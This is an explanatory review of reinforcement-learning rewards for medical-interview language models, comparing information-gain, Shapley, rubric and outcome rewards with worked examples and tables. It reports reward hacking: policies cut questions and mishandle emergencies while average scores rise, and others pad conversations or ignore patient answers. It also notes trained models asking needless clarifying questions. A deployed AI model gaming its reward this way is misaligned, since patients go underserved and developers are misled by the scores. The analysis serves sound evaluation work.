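The table shows a flaw in the formula as printed. A question that almost certainly won't reveal a fact scores as high as one that almost certainly will. If 12 facts remain, a question irrelevant to all of them scores about 8.6 bits, and so does a question that is nearly sure to reveal one of them and is irrelevant to the rest. Verma and colleagues want to favour questions that uncover new facts, but this formula gives higher scores to questions with predictable results. Adding up the probabilities themselves would match their aim better, because the sum is the expected number of new facts.

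IGFT also uses GPT-4o-mini to judge question quality. The judge scores each question from 0 to 1 on how much new information it is likely to bring, how specific it is, how well the patient is likely to respond, how relevant it is to the patient's complaint and how many aspects of the case it could uncover. The method adds this score to the information gain with a weight of 0.3. The judge is meant to stop the policy from asking irrelevant or inappropriate questions just to gain information. If the training code follows the printed formula, the judge matters more than its weight suggests, because when a good question and an irrelevant one tie on information gain, only the judge's score makes the good one more likely next time.

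The DeepSeek model's F1 score rose from 0.368 to 0.408 on 48 unseen Avey cases and from 0.256 to 0.289 on 50 hospital cases from MIMIC-IV. The Llama model's score rose from 0.367 to 0.384 and from 0.308 to 0.336 on the same two sets. F1 here compares whole statements in the policy's written history with those in the reference. These results compare the complete method with the untrained models, so they don't separate the effects of the entropy formula and the judge. GPT-4o-mini also extracted and matched the statements, so the same model played the patient, helped set the reward and marked the results.

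The score can also penalize a history for including negative findings that the reference omits. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the policy correctly reports chest pain and dizziness and adds that the patient has no fever or cough. Both negative findings count as errors because the reference doesn't mention fever or cough. This is a weakness because negative findings can matter for diagnosis. For a woman with a sudden headache, "no stiff neck" could be one of the most useful lines in the note.

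### Facts that matter together

Counting facts one at a time misses how they combine. A sudden headache has several possible causes, and so does a stiff neck, but the two together point strongly to a bleed. Suppose that either fact alone improves the policy's prediction by 0.2 and that both together improve it by 0.8. If each question's reward is the improvement that follows it, the first question gets 0.2 and the second gets 0.6. A policy that asked about onset first would get three times as much reward for asking about neck stiffness, merely because it asked that question second.

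The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes the effect of order by averaging each fact's contribution over every order in which the facts could arrive. Each fact adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so each earns (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, and the credits add up to the full 0.8. Another common method, removing one fact at a time and measuring the loss, would give each fact 0.6, for a total of 1.2, which is more than the two facts achieved together.

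ProMed uses Shapley values to decide how much each recorded fact is worth. Ding and colleagues define the value of a set of facts as the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the correct answer when given only those facts. Ten facts can form 1,024 different sets, so the researchers estimate the Shapley values from random orderings of the facts and stop when the estimates stabilize. They also recalculate the values during training, since a fact that was decisive for the untrained model may matter less later.

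After each reply, the policy summarizes what it has learned about the patient, and another language model checks which recorded facts the summary contains. The reward for a question is the total weight of the facts newly added to the summary. The policy therefore gets no reward for a fact that the patient mentioned but the summary omits, or for asking again about a fact already in the summary. The weights of all the facts add up to 1, so the policy can't keep earning reward by padding the conversation, as it can in DoctorAgent-RL.

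ProMed converts Shapley values into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total. This weakens the distinction between facts that contributed and facts that didn't. For example, Shapley values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 become weights of about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25, so the fact that contributed nothing gets two-thirds as much weight as each of the important ones. The gap widens when the Shapley values are larger.

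ProMed gives a further reward for a correct final answer and divides part of it among the questions in proportion to the information each one revealed. Unlike in standard GRPO, a question that revealed nothing gets no share.

Ding and colleagues made their cases by hiding some of the facts in multiple-choice questions from MedQA and CMB, a collection of Chinese medical exams. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and scored them against the answer key. On MedQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.6% with the full method and 54.6% with ordinary GRPO, a difference within the reported margins of error. The information reward mattered more when they trained the model on MedQA and tested it on CMB, where it scored 45.5% with the reward and 40.8% without it. An untrained model told to ask questions scored 44.5% on CMB, so training without the information reward had made the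 model worse on that exam.

### Scoring every turn

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards every turn using a model judge's scores, from −5 to +5, on eight qualities: safety, reasoning, medical accuracy, information gathering, completeness, agreement with the expert standard for the case, empathy and humility. Information gathering accounts for about 13% of the total weight. The final diagnosis earns a separate reward of 1, 0.5 or 0.

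The scores normally combine into a weighted average between −1 and 1, but some failures override it. A negative score for safety sets the reward for the turn to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. Without these overrides, a turn with −1 for safety and +5 for everything else would receive 0.81, so the policy could make up for dangerous advice with a warm tone.

Doctor-R1 also stores turns that earned high rewards. When the policy faces a new situation, the system retrieves 30 similar turns, favoring those with higher rewards. A second model selects two, and the policy receives a record of what it did in them before it writes its next message. The choice of examples strongly affects performance. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, the system scored 36.3 with its normal examples, 31.7 with none and 22.0 with random ones.

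Lai and colleagues trained Doctor-R1, which started as Qwen3-8B, on 100,000 simulated conversations of up to ten turns, with cases from real clinical dialogues. Training raised its HealthBench score from 25.1 to 36.3, but only to 32.6 without the turn-by-turn reward. Separate copies of Qwen3-8B played the patient and judged the training conversations, so the judge may share Doctor-R1's blind spots. GPT-4.1 scored HealthBench, which makes the improvement more convincing than a rise in the training reward would be. Two licensed physicians rated Doctor-R1's clinical skills as comparable to those of larger models, including GPT-5.

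These systems are hard to compare across papers, even on the same benchmark. Feng and colleagues report a HealthBench score of 22.3 for DoctorAgent-RL and rank it first among the small open models they compared. In tests by Lai and colleagues on 500 English-language cases, it scored 15.8 and ranked behind two other small medical models. Both groups used GPT-4.1 as the judge. A different selection of cases may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to change which system looks best.

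### Trying several questions at the same point

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ATPO*, give no reward for questions. A correct final answer receives 3, a wrong one 0 and an answer in an invalid format −1. Their method, adaptive tree policy optimization, is meant to identify which questions made the correct answer more likely.

At each turn, the policy writes four possible messages. The simulated patient answers any that are questions, and a second model, the critic, estimates the final reward for each branch of the conversation. If the estimates differ widely or don't match the critic's earlier estimate, training continues with all four branches. Otherwise, it usually continues with one branch picked at random. Most of the computing time therefore goes to points in the conversation where the choice of question seems to matter, or where the critic's estimates are uncertain.

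The credit for a question is the critic's estimate of the expected reward after the reply minus its estimate before the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one earns none, and the policy has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The expected reward is then 1.5. If asking about the onset of the headache raises the chance to 90%, the expected reward rises to 2.7 and the question's credit is 1.2. A question that leaves the chance at 50% gets zero. This measures a question's effect on the final answer without counting facts or calculating the entropy of the possible diagnoses.

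Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 14,256 cases made from exam questions. Each conversation was limited to eight turns, including the answer. The largest model reached 64.1% on MedQA, compared with 57.9% for GRPO with the same reward. With prompting alone, GPT-4o scored 63.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7%, though both are now old. Changing the simulated patient at test time made little difference, as with ProMed.

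The share of questions the simulated patient could answer also rose steadily during training, although the policy wasn't rewarded for getting answers. DoctorAgent-RL's information points may therefore teach something a policy can learn from the final result alone.

The next table compares the largest trained models from Ding and colleagues and Cao and colleagues with simpler versions of the same models. MedMCQA is another set of medical exam questions. The two research groups start by revealing different amounts of information, so only scores within a row are comparable.

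| Method and test | Answering at once | Told to ask questions | After SFT | GRPO paid for the answer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMed, MedQA | 48.3% | 40.1% | 52.6% | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| ProMed, CMB | 44.1% | 44.5% | 51.8% | 51.4% | 59.3% |
| ATPO, MedQA | 45.2% | 46.0% | 53.8% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| ATPO, MedMCQA | 46.2% | 41.6% | 46.9% | 51.1% | 53.7% |

Simply telling a model to ask questions lowered its accuracy substantially in two of the four rows and barely raised it in the others. The chance to gather more facts didn't help models that asked poor questions or couldn't use the answers. Training fixed much of this, but some of the improvement may come from practice with the exam. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on the correct CMB answers without any conversations, it scored 49.9%, achieving more than a third of the full method's gain over answering immediately.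 The same kind of training added almost nothing on MedQA.

### When less uncertainty doesn't help the patient

Some uncertainty makes no difference to what the patient should do. If migraine and tension headache both call for a painkiller and rest tonight, moving the odds between them from 50–50 to 90–10 reduces the entropy by 0.37 nats but leaves the advice unchanged. A 2% chance of a bleed has an entropy of only 0.10 nats, so even a question that settles whether there is a bleed can't gain more than that.

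Murphy and Saenz's reward gives a very different ranking. If missing a bleed scores −10, as in the earlier example, sending everyone home scores 0.78 on average. A perfect question about the bleed raises the average to 1, before the penalty for asking.

| What the question distinguishes | Information gain | Improvement in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine from tension headache | 0.37 nats | 0 |
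| A bleed from a harmless headache | 0.10 nats | 0.22 |

A policy that maximizes information gain would ask about migraine first, and with only one question left, it would not ask about the bleed. Decision theorists call the right-hand column the value of information. To calculate it, someone has to state how bad each mistake is, which entropy does not measure.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether the policy is right. Moving from 50–50 to 90–10 reduces entropy by 0.37 nats even if the 90% is on the wrong diagnosis. If a developer calculates information gain from the policy's own confidence, the policy can increase its reward by becoming confident too soon, which is premature closure. ProMed avoids this by measuring the probability of the correct answer, and Murphy and Saenz avoid it by calculating probabilities from their simulator.

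Questions that rule out danger are especially hard to reward by counting facts. Most people with headaches don't have a bleed, and many of their records don't mention the neck. If the record doesn't mention it, asking the patient whether her neck is stiff earns nothing in ProMed, and in DoctorAgent-RL the model can lose two points if she refuses to answer. A doctor asks anyway, because a "yes" is rare but could point to a bleed.

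Collecting more facts doesn't reliably produce better diagnoses. Lai and colleagues tested several models on MAQuE, a benchmark that uses simulated patients to measure diagnostic accuracy and how much of the case a model's questions cover. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but scored only 29.5 for coverage, while GPT-4.1 scored 46.0 for coverage and had an accuracy of 60%. GPT-5 may have more medical knowledge and so need fewer facts. Even so, a reward for coverage would have favoured GPT-4.1 over the more accurate GPT-5.

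Training a model to seek information can also make it ask when it already knows enough. Ding and colleagues tested ProMed on general questions outside medicine, only some of which needed clarification. When clarification was necessary, the trained model chose the right action 80% of the time, up from 60% before training. When the question was already clear, its success rate fell from 48% to 34%. They call this caution desirable in high-stakes fields, but in an emergency another question can delay the call for an ambulance.

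ATPO avoids the problems with entropy by measuring how each question changes the chance of a correct answer, but an exam's answer key counts all mistakes equally. The policy loses as much reward for confusing migraine with a tension headache as for sending home a woman with a bleed. If 2% of headache patients have a bleed, a perfect question about it can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points, so the reward for learning to ask it is small. Doctor-R1's veto does treat dangerous mistakes differently, but only if the judge detects the danger in a single turn. A polite question about sleep looks safe, even when the policy should have asked how suddenly the headache began.

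## When only the final decision is rewarded

Cao and colleagues' policies learned to ask better questions even though only the final answer earned a reward. Murphy and Saenz found that policies trained with a reward based on the final decision can also learn to stop asking. They used the reward from the headache example, the value of the decision minus 0.03 for each question. Their simulated clinics were simple enough for a computer to calculate the best possible sequence of questions, so they could measure how far each trained policy fell short of it and with which patients.

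### Three clinics with a known best policy

In the refill task, a patient wants to renew a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The policy can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function or dehydration, before it approves, changes, refuses or escalates the request. In the diagnosis task, an adult has acute chest or abdominal pain. The policy can ask about 18 findings and choose among five decisions, from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In the dosing task, the policy can ask about only six findings before it chooses no treatment, a reduced dose or a full dose of a blood thinner. The patient's risks of clotting and bleeding are both hidden.

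The simulator contains all the probabilities and values needed to calculate, after any set of answers, whether another question is worth the 0.03 penalty and which question to ask. For one patient with chest pain, the best policy asks about a blood marker of heart damage, the heart tracing, breathlessness and blood pressure, and then starts emergency treatment. This policy is best only under the simulator's table of values, which Murphy and Saenz made up and no clinical experts have validated.

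They trained MedGemma-4B, a small version of Google's open medical model with 4 billion parameters, using 60 GRPO updates per run. They tested the policies on 60 new cases per task, with 12 conversations per case, and counted a conversation as successful if its reward came within 0.03 of the best policy's.

### A patient who needed emergency treatment

One of the test patients has abdominal pain and a hidden condition that calls for emergency treatment. The best policy asks four questions and treats her. The decision earns 0.95 and the questions subtract 0.12, so the reward is 0.83. The policy trained on the outcome reward most often asked one question and admitted her to hospital, in 6 of 12 conversations. Admission earns only 0.20 for this patient and the question subtracts 0.03, so the reward is 0.17.

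Admission is a middling choice that does reasonably well for many patients, so a policy that relies on it can have a good average score. The average can even rise while the policy gets emergencies wrong. Suppose a test set has 60 patients, 2 of them high-risk, and training lowers the policy's score on each high-risk patient from 0.83 to 0.17. This lowers the average by 2 × 0.66 / 60 = 0.022. If training also removes one harmless question from each of the other 58 conversations, adding 0.03 to each score, that raises the average by 58 × 0.03 / 60 = 0.029. The average is then 0.007 higher overall, even though the policy now mishandles every emergency.

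With these numbers, the trade increases the average reward when fewer than about 4.3% of patients are high-risk. A developer could prevent this by penalizing missed emergencies more heavily, as in the headache example, or by including more emergencies in training.

GRPO can make the imbalance worse because it ignores the absolute size of the gap between scores. If the 300 training cases had the same mix as the test set, only about 10 were high-risk. A difference of 0.03 between attempts at one of the other 290 or so cases could change the policy as much as a difference of 0.66 between attempts at a high-risk case.

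### What happened in the diagnosis task

Murphy and Saenz compared the outcome reward with a version that adds credit for information:

R = U[μ][a] − c · n + λ · (reduction in uncertainty)

The new term is the entropy credit described earlier, weighted by λ. They used λ = 0.2 for diagnosis and left the term out of all test scores. They also tried training the interview and the decision separately. The policy first practises asking questions and is rewarded for collecting findings that reveal the patient's condition. It then practises deciding from those findings alone and is rewarded for the decision.

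In the table below, the outcome and information-credit rows are averages over three training runs, and the other rows come from single runs. The best policy asks roughly 3.9 questions.

| Training | Average value | Value on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases with a success in 12 tries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
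| With information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, update 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, update 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The outcome reward raised the average by 0.034. About 0.02 of that came from asking 0.7 fewer questions, so better decisions added only about 0.014. Scores on high-risk cases fell by 0.062, but these are 2 cases in 60, so the drop lowered the average by 0.002, which a developer who watched only the average would never notice.

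With information credit, the average rose by 0.062 over the untrained model, mostly because the policy made better decisions. Asking fewer questions explains about 0.013 of the gain. But the policy still asked only about half as many questions as the best policy. Its interviews were still shortest on the high-risk cases, where a mistake would do the most harm, at between 1.1 and 1.5 questions. The credit therefore improved which questions the policy asked more than how long it kept asking.

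Separating the phases seems to solve this at update 40, when the policy succeeded at least once with both high-risk patients. But it was already asking people with nothing seriously wrong too many questions, and the share of harmless cases with at least one success in 12 tries had fallen from 48% to 4%. Murphy and Saenz also chose that version by looking at its test results, which makes it look better than it would on new cases. Twenty updates later, the advantage on high-risk cases was gone and the policy was asking even more questions.

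The evidence on emergencies is very thin, because all the high-risk figures in the table come from the same two patients. The untrained model succeeded at least once with one of them, and the collapse reported in the paper is one of three outcome-trained runs failing with that patient. Outcome training may well have harmed high-risk patients, but two patients are too few to show how much. The 35 moderate-risk cases are better evidence that information credit helps, although the standard deviation between runs was 18 percentage points without the credit and 10 with it, and the averages for the two rewards overlap between runs. There is stronger evidence that outcome training reduced the number of questions, since the three outcome-trained runs differed little from one another and all started from the same model.

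### How much to pay for information

In the dosing task, the policy is sensitive to λ. A useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 nats and carries a penalty of 0.03, so the information credit offsets the penalty only if λ is at least 0.03 / 0.33, or about 0.09. At λ = 0.03 the credit is about 0.01, so asking lowers the total reward unless the answer improves the policy's decision. At λ = 0.2 the credit is about 0.066, so asking adds a net 0.036 to the reward even if the answer doesn't change the decision.

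| λ | Average value | Questions | Conversations with one question | Value for patients at high risk of clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.022 | 2.76 | 74% | 0.396 |
| 0 | −0.012 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.67 | 62% | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.10 | 31% | 0.446 |

Murphy and Saenz describe λ = 0.1 as the best-calibrated setting because the best policy asks 2.77 questions on average. But if 62% of conversations contained exactly one question, the rest must have averaged more than five to bring the overall figure to 2.67. The best policy's average looks well calibrated because the policy asks some patients too few questions and others too many. The untrained model had the same pattern in a more extreme form.

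The last column shows that a safety score for a single group can be misleading. The policy with λ = 0.03 did best for patients at high risk of clots, even though it asked almost no questions. Murphy and Saenz inspected the conversations without information credit, which had a similar pattern, and found that the policy treated aggressively without assessing risk. Giving a blood thinner freely suits patients who are likely to clot, but it can harm other patients who are likely to bleed.

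No single λ works for every task. With λ = 0.2, the policy asked too few questions in the diagnosis task and too many in the dosing task. The exact values in the dosing table shouldn't guide the choice of λ, because each row is one training run and only six patients were at high risk of clots. The change in the number of questions is more believable than the differences in value, because it is large and mostly follows from the arithmetic.

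### Training a careful model to ask less

In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz trained the model to imitate 800 example conversations that showed the format and sensible safety questions. They then continued training with each of the two rewards.

| Refill policy | Average value | Value on high-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After imitation (SFT) | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
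| SFT, then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| SFT, then information credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model more careful and slightly better with high-risk patients, but its average performance fell because it investigated harmless requests too thoroughly. With every reward tested, reinforcement learning raised average performance above the untrained model's but made performance with high-risk patients far worse than the untrained model's.

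Murphy and Saenz say that cutting questions was the easiest way to raise the reward, but that can't be the whole explanation. Going from 2.8 questions to 1.3 adds 0.045 to the reward, while the average reward rose by 0.113, so the policy must also have made better decisions about patients who weren't high-risk. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of the question penalty. The policy became quicker and more accurate with most patients, and a real clinic might be pleased with it until a high-risk patient came in. The test set had seven high-risk patients, and the fall in their scores lowered the average by about 0.019.

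Information credit improved the score on high-risk patients early in training. At an early checkpoint, the policy with the credit scored 0.205 on them, compared with −0.007 for the policy without it, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end. Stopping early might have kept the benefit. A developer would have to choose the stopping point using a separate set of cases with enough high-risk patients, to avoid repeating the mistake of choosing a checkpoint on the test data. The experiment also had only one run for each reward.

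### A gap that training didn't repair

Imitation has the opposite problem when the examples leave something out. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk cases from the examples for the diagnosis task, trained a model on the rest, and then tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning. They tested the results on 200 cases, 14 of which were high-risk.

| Diagnosis policy | Average value | Value on high-risk cases | High-risk cases with a success in 12 tries | Questions |
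|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on biased examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Then information credit | 0.236 | 0.092 | 14% | 2.2 |
| Then separate phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 36% | 4.3 |

The biased model looks excellent on average, but it usually does very badly with high-risk patients. It still finds the right course for each of them at least once in 12 tries. Both methods made these successes rarer, even though GRPO needs only an occasional success to reinforce. The policies avoided the worst decisions more often, which has some value for patients, but they settled on mediocre ones. The policy trained with information credit asked high-risk patients only 1.4 questions on average. Training with separate phases led the policy to ask all patients more questions, and it lost most of its ability to recognize when a patient was fine.

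These two runs leave open whether reinforcement learning can repair such a gap. Murphy and Saenz suggest, but didn't test, adding the missing examples, showing the policy more high-risk cases, or rewarding it separately for those cases. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO would have had no such choices to reinforce.

### Two checks before training and an audit afterwards

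Two quick checks can show in advance that reinforcement learning has little chance of helping. Murphy and Saenz first measure how much there is to gain from asking questions, by taking the value of the best policy and subtracting the value of the best single decision made for everyone without asking anything. The difference was 0.161 for diagnosis and 0.075 for dosing, which may be why better-calibrated questioning didn't improve the average for dosing. In the headache example, the difference is 0.07 with one bleed in ten, and zero with two in a hundred under the original table, because the best policy then doesn't ask.

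This check requires a simulator that can calculate the best policy. A developer who uses a language model to play patients doesn't have one, and would have to estimate the gain by comparing decisions made from the opening message with decisions made from the full record.

The other check, described earlier, is whether the starting model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. This is easy to pass, since a model that succeeds in only one try out of ten will still pass 72% of the time. The check is useful before training, to find out whether the model produces any successes for GRPO to reinforce, but it is a poor measure of safety because a real patient gets one conversation. After reinforcement learning in the refill task, the policies still succeeded at least once with every high-risk patient, although their typical conversations with those patients had become much worse.

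The diagnosis task passed both checks, but the outcome reward still shortened the interviews. Murphy and Saenz therefore audit the conversations after training as well as the scores. They look for decisions made without asking questions, policies that repeatedly decide after one question, and emergency treatment that the findings don't support. They also flag policies that choose an intermediate decision too often, question patients with harmless conditions at length, or do worse on high-risk cases while their average score rises. The audit exposed the aggressive dosing policy, which looked successful from its scores alone.

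Separate scores for high-risk patients are the easiest of these measures to adopt, but they need enough patients. If 2 in 60 cases are emergencies, a random test set would need about 3,000 cases to include 100. A simulator can generate emergencies directly, so there is little reason to test on only two. Murphy and Saenz plan larger high-risk groups, a 27-billion-parameter model and a blinded review by a clinician. The larger model matters because a 4-billion-parameter model may take shortcuts that are unnecessary for a stronger one.

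### The same shortcut in other experiments

Independent evidence suggests that a model's rising score can hide a failure to get information from the patient. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MediQ, a set of medical questions in which a simulated patient reveals details only when asked. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, with no penalty for asking questions. The reward rose during training, but the number of new facts obtained per question did not.

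They then replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown." This lowered the model's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training and from 61.00 to 55.50 after it. Training had therefore added about 20 points when the patient answered and 25 when every reply was "Unknown," so the whole improvement could have come from better guessing based on the opening facts. After training, the model also changed its answer less during the conversation. This is close to premature closure, although it helped the score on MediQ.

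Zou and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. A good question increases the reward only if the model uses the answer, so a model that often ignores answers gets just as much reward for a poor question. It then asks poor questions and gets little practice in using good answers. To test this explanation, they kept the questions fixed and had a stronger model interpret the replies. This made the link between informative questions and reward much stronger, which supports their explanation.

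Their remedy labels each question by whether the patient revealed something new, then moves credit within a conversation from unproductive questions to productive ones without changing the final reward. This raised MediQ scores by about 7 to 11 points, depending on the model and on whether it also got credit for using the answers well. Like other rewards for new facts, the method can credit a question that reveals something useless. The experiment confirms that outcome rewards can fail to teach questioning, but it doesn't show that they harm high-risk patients, because MediQ doesn't single out emergencies.

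It also shows that removing the 0.03 penalty wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The penalty directly rewards asking less, but a policy can fail to use the patient's answers even without it. The test with blank replies would be worth adding to any experiment that uses exam questions, because it needs no judge and no knowledge of the best policy.

*Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that order tests and search medical sources. Under standard GRPO with a reward at the end, the agents used their tools less and wrote increasingly long single replies. Murphy and Saenz's conversations got shorter instead, but in both cases training replaced investigation with easier behavior. The comparison is loose because the reward in the GYM study also included points for procedure, safety, format and coherence.

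Chatbots already in use often answer too soon, though nobody outside the companies can say whether outcome rewards cause this. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested five models on HealthBench questions. On questions that physicians thought needed more context but that contained no obvious sign of danger, GPT-5.4 closed prematurely least often, at 73.2%, and DeepSeek R1 most often, at 96.1%. The woman who writes that she has had an awful headache since yesterday could easily fall into this group. On urgent questions that needed more context, the rates were between 5.0% and 35.8%. A prompt about safety lowered the overall rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

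Rewards can also push policies towards more thorough interviews. Liévin and colleagues report that training on whole consultations reduced both missed critical questions and missed red flags by about a third. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, kept a reward for the final diagnosis but made most of it depend on the evidence behind it:

R = d · (0.10 + 0.90 · √k)

Here d is the credit for a correct diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and k is the fraction of the available specialist image reports that the policy obtained. A fully correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing however many reports the policy has, so the policy can't collect reward just by asking easy questions, as it can in DoctorAgent-RL.

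Zhan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on cases of rare disease. Compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 24.7% to 37.1%, and the model obtained 73.2% of the available test findings, up from 57.1%. The score still rose from 18.8% to 32.5% when they counted only correct diagnoses for which the model had obtained at least half the findings. So a model can both improve its final answers and investigate more.

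The new formula may not be the reason, because Zhan and colleagues also raised the limit on examinations and tests in stages, from 10 turns to 20. This gave the policy practice with longer investigations. Their ablation study varies the training algorithm and case selection but doesn't remove the link between evidence and reward. The formula can also teach a policy to order scans that a patient doesn't need, because it gives every report the same value and has no penalty for obtaining one.

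## Rewarding against case-specific checklists: Baichuan-M2 and M3

A program can check a diagnosis against the case record, but much of a good consultation has no single correct answer. If a woman has a headache, one doctor might begin with a question and another with a warning, and both replies could be good. A third might name the right condition but forget to tell her when to call an ambulance.

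To turn such judgements into a score, a model judge answers yes or no to each weighted criterion in a rubric. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describe two medical models that the Chinese company Baichuan trained this way. The criteria change from case to case, because a list written for a headache is of little use for judging a conversation about insulin.

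### Two replies to the same message

Suppose the woman writes, "I've had an awful headache since yesterday. What can I take?" Reply A is "I'm sorry, that sounds miserable. Did it reach its worst within seconds or build up over hours? If it was sudden, or your neck is stiff, call an ambulance now." Reply B is "I'm sorry you're in pain. This is a tension headache. Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, up to four times a day." The criteria below are invented, but their weights fall in the range used for both Baichuan models, −10 to 10.

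| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how quickly the headache reached full strength | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Says to call an ambulance if the onset was sudden or her neck is stiff | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Names a suitable painkiller and its maximum dose | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Acknowledges her pain | +2 | Met | Met |
| States a diagnosis without asking about red flags | −6 | Not met | Met |

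M3's formula is

R = (sum of the weights met − sum of all negative weights) / sum of the absolute weights

The subtraction makes the lowest possible score 0. Reply A meets criteria worth 20 points, so it scores (20 + 6) / 30 = 0.87. Reply B earns 6 points and loses 6, so it scores (0 + 6) / 30 = 0.20. An empty reply would also score 0.20, because it earns no points and makes no mistakes. A reply that left out the most important sentence, the one about the ambulance, but did everything else right would still get a high score of 0.67.

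The judge can also misread a negative criterion. Dou and colleagues found that it sometimes assessed whether the reply was good instead of whether the bad behavior was present. If the judge made that error on the last row, reply A's score would fall to 0.67 and reply B's would rise to 0.40. Dou and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the judge separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

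### Where Baichuan-M2's criteria and patients come from

Writing criteria by hand for every training conversation would take too long, so Dou and colleagues trained a model, the rubric generator, to write them. Medical experts first chose what to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions and empathy. A language model drafted criteria, and the experts selected the ones that fitted each case and set their weights. Language models then expanded these examples into a larger training set for the rubric generator.

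To test the generator, they compared its criteria with the experts' choices on 100 cases and reported 92.7% consistency. The test was lenient because two criteria counted as consistent if GPT-4.1 judged that they assessed the same dimension. The figure therefore doesn't show that the generator picks out the one red flag that matters in a case, or gives it enough weight.

Each of M2's simulated patients combines a de-identified clinical record with a Myers-Briggs personality type and a social background. A patient who is short of money, for example, may resist an expensive treatment. One component writes the patient's replies, another checks them against the record, and a third decides when the conversation is over. Splitting the work this way let the team use smaller, cheaper models, which on their own tended to reveal too much, contradict the record or fail to end the conversation.

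M2 has 32 billion parameters and started as a general Qwen2.5 model. It was first trained on medical texts mixed with general and mathematical material, then with SFT on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical. Reinforcement learning began with problems that have definite answers, moved to open-ended medical questions scored with rubrics, and ended with consultations with simulated patients.

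The team also changed GRPO so that it no longer divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of three conversations that scored 0.81 and one that scored 0.78, standard GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of −1.73. M2's version gives it about −0.02, so a trivial difference in score has little effect.

### Scoring one reply at a time

In the consultation stage, M2's reward covers a single reply. After each exchange with the simulated patient, the system passes part of the conversation to the rubric generator, which writes criteria for the next reply. The policy then writes that reply, and the judge scores it against them. If the patient has just mentioned a stiff neck, the new criteria might include sending her to hospital at once.

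This gives credit to the reply that earned it, which an outcome reward can't do. But no part of the reward depends on how the consultation ends. The policy can score well for asking when symptoms began, and again for a sympathetic follow-up, without ever reaching a decision. Liévin and colleagues similarly criticize M2 for optimizing fragments instead of complete encounters. Dou and colleagues list training on full conversations as future work.

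Slices also make it easier to discard faulty simulations. The team removes conversations that run far too long, or in which the simulated patient repeats itself or starts acting as the doctor, so that the policy doesn't learn from them. The filter could also remove some useful practice, since real patients repeat themselves too, often because the doctor hasn't answered them.

Rubric training made M2's replies longer, because a reply that covers more meets more criteria. To counter this, the team added a bonus of 4 / √length, with length measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). A 1,600-token reply gets 0.10 and a 400-token reply gets 0.20. On the headache rubric, that 0.10 difference is worth more than acknowledging her pain (0.07) but less than naming the painkiller (0.13).

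The bonus applies only when the replies to a question are already good. About 80% of those replies qualify, because the formula sets the cut-off at the 20th percentile, although Dou and colleagues describe the bonus as reserved for high-performing replies. In their experiment, replies became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench kept rising.

M2 could still be long-winded. In one example, a trainee doctor asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 units to 20. M2 recommends 18, in a reply that lists more than 30 points, including an anaesthesia consultation for the delivery. The team prefers this to the reply from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They say gpt-oss-120B ignored the danger of low blood sugar, but its reply, as printed in the paper, warns about this several times.

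### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, or almost ten criteria per conversation. The model under test writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 usually marks it. One criterion adds points for advising the user to see a professional, and another subtracts points for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria the reply meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. On the headache rubric, reply A would score 20 / 24 = 0.83 and reply B would score 0.

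The team reported in September 2025 that M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Only GPT-5 scored higher, at 46.2. M2 scored 60.1 on the full benchmark.

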